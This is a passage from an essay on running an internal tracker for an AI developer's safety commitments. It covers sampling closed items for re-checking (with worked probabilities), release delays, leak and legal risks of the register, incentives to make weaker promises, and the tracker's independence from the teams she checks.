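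### Re-checking closed items

The tracker will make mistakes too, so someone outside her team should re-check some of the items she has closed. Suppose the team closed 60 items in a year and was wrong about six. A re-checker who picks 20 of the 60 at random will probably find at least one of the six.

To calculate the probability, start with the chance that she misses all of them. The first wrong item has a 40 in 60 chance of being among the 40 she doesn't pick. If it is, 39 of the other 59 items are also unpicked, so the second has a 39 in 59 chance of escaping, and so on:

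(40/60) × (39/59) × (38/58) × (37/57) × (36/56) × (35/55) ≈ 0.077

The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.077 = 0.923, or about 92%. On average she would find two.

The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and numbers of wrong items.

| Items re-checked, out of 60 | If 1 is wrong | If 3 are wrong | If 6 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| 10 | 17% | 43% | 68% |
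| 20 | 33% | 71% | 92% |
| 30 | 50% | 88% | 99% |

Checking a sample of 20 items is a good way to detect a careless team, but it would miss a single wrongly closed item two times out of three. That item could be the alarm that detects the theft of model weights. The company should therefore re-check every item whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and randomly sample the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the re-checker recognises every wrong closure she re-checks. If she recognises only half of them, the 92% falls to about 67%. A missing report is easy to recognise, but a weak argument that a safeguard works is much harder, so the true figure will depend on what the company promised.

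Re-checking doesn't have to take much time. At two working days per item, 20 items would take 40 days a year. By comparison, Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan allows 100 days for a single audit of how a developer tests for dangerous cyber abilities.

### Slower releases

Routine tracking would take little of the owners' time. If each of 60 commitments needs three hours of an owner's time every quarter, that is 720 hours a year, or 90 working days spread across the company. A serious delay is more likely when the tracker finds that a safeguard isn't ready shortly before a release. The safeguard would be unfinished even if nobody had checked, so the company can't fairly blame the whole delay on tracking.

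But a tracker can also cause delays by asking for unnecessary evidence or taking too long to read it. The limit of five working days helps with this, but she may accept weak evidence to meet the deadline. Schuett warns that developers' eagerness to release models could put auditors under pressure to rush. If she runs out of time, the item should stay open and the directors should know that she hasn't finished checking it, though they can still approve the release.

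Collecting evidence automatically from central records like the ones Anthropic is planning would save more time. Building them costs far more than tracking alone could justify, but developers have good security reasons to do it anyway.

### Leaks

A full register would be useful to a thief, because it would list the company's unfinished defences and when the company expects to complete them. To reduce this risk, the register could contain only a neutral description of each sensitive item, while the evidence stays on the secure system where the engineers keep it. The tracker would record who examined the evidence, when, and what that person concluded. If the tracker also records each file's fingerprint, a later reviewer can tell whether the evidence has changed since.

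The drawback is that fewer people can notice a mistake. If only two trackers may see how the company protects its weights, their colleagues can't tell whether they judged the evidence well. An outside specialist could examine the same evidence in a clean room once a year, but this would cost money and give one more person access to the secrets. Most commitments, such as publishing a report or consulting the board, need none of these precautions. A company that restricts the whole register on security grounds is probably hiding more than it needs to.

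### Records in a lawsuit

In a lawsuit, the register could give the other side's lawyers a dated list of everything the company failed to do. Staff may worry too. Schuett notes that they might actively oppose internal audit if they could be personally liable for their mistakes.

Having the company's lawyers run the register so that it counts as confidential legal advice would probably protect less than executives hope. In American law, the confidentiality covers communications with the lawyer, not the underlying facts. It would also let the lawyers decide which directors and engineers could read the entries, even though the register is meant to tell people about problems.

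A better approach is to train trackers to write down facts and leave out speculation. "The test due on May 1 had not run by May 8" is useful to the board, and a court could probably learn the same thing from the engineers' emails. "Management doesn't care about testing" is an opinion, and it would do the company much more harm. The records would be less frank, since trackers will sometimes have to leave out a well-founded suspicion that they can't yet prove. They could raise it with a director in person, although a court can ask about conversations too.

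The company also shouldn't delete entries quickly to keep them out of court. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a developer's routine deletion of old logs destroyed the evidence before anyone could investigate an incident. Deleting register entries this way would lose the original dates and wording that the register was supposed to preserve.

These measures can't remove the legal risk entirely. A company that reads about a danger in its register and does nothing will look worse in court than one that never knew, so the register is a liability for executives who don't intend to act on it.

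### Easier promises

If executives judge owners by the share of commitments they meet, owners will promise less. An engineer who thinks she can finish in June will write September, and a team that could test every model will promise to test "relevant" ones. Publishing a percentage for the whole company would give executives the same incentive.

It would help to keep such percentages out of bonuses and press releases, but directors will still form an impression of who delivers. The company could also ask each owner to estimate her chance of meeting each goal. Anthropic already describes its confidence in some goals as "moderate" or "high". Numerical estimates could help a tracker spot an owner who always sets cautious goals. Suppose the owner gives ten unrelated goals a 70% chance each. If her estimates are right, she should meet about seven, and would meet all ten only about 3% of the time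 (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). If she does meet all ten, her next goals can probably be more ambitious.

Owners could learn to understate their chances of meeting easy goals, so someone else should independently estimate the chances for a few goals. These estimates take expert time. An owner may also need several years to get through ten goals, so the method works better for a department than for one person.

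Sometimes a softer promise is a better one, as Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about Anthropic's old requirements. A tracker shouldn't resist every such change, and she would lose the owners' cooperation if she did. Under the illustrative rules, a public promise can become weaker only if the board approves the change and the reason for it. This takes some of the directors' time and gives owners another reason to promise little in public. The register should therefore include internal commitments, where owners have less reason to worry about how a missed date will look.

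### A tracker who depends on the people she checks

An engineer could tell the tracker that a test is "functionally equivalent" to the one the company promised, and the tracker might not know whether that is true. If she asks the engineer's colleagues, they may share his view or need his goodwill, so she could follow every rule and still close the milestone wrongly.

Defining the evidence in advance reduces this problem, because an expert only has to help once, when the milestone is set and nobody yet needs it to look complete. A generalist can then do many of the checks, such as comparing fingerprints or looking for 100 jobs in a log. But a fixed test can become outdated as models change. Schuett points out that nobody has yet developed auditing methods for the most advanced AI, and that any such methods could quickly become outdated.

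The tracker needs a budget to bring in someone who doesn't work for the owner when a judgement requires expertise. She could borrow a researcher from another safety team for a week, which is cheap and keeps secrets inside the company. But the two teams may compete for computing power, or the researcher may hope to join the owner's team. An outside specialist has fewer such ties but costs more, needs time to understand the company's systems, and may have to work in a clean room. It makes sense to save outsiders for the few commitments whose failure would be most dangerous.

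The tracker can also learn from employees who aren't involved in preparing the official evidence. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its staff can suggest safety improvements in a general forum. If an owner proposes closing a milestone in the same week that three engineers complain about the safeguard in the forum, the tracker can tell that she should get a second opinion, even if she doesn't understand the technical details. She needs permission to read the forum, though, and engineers may write less freely once they know she can read it.
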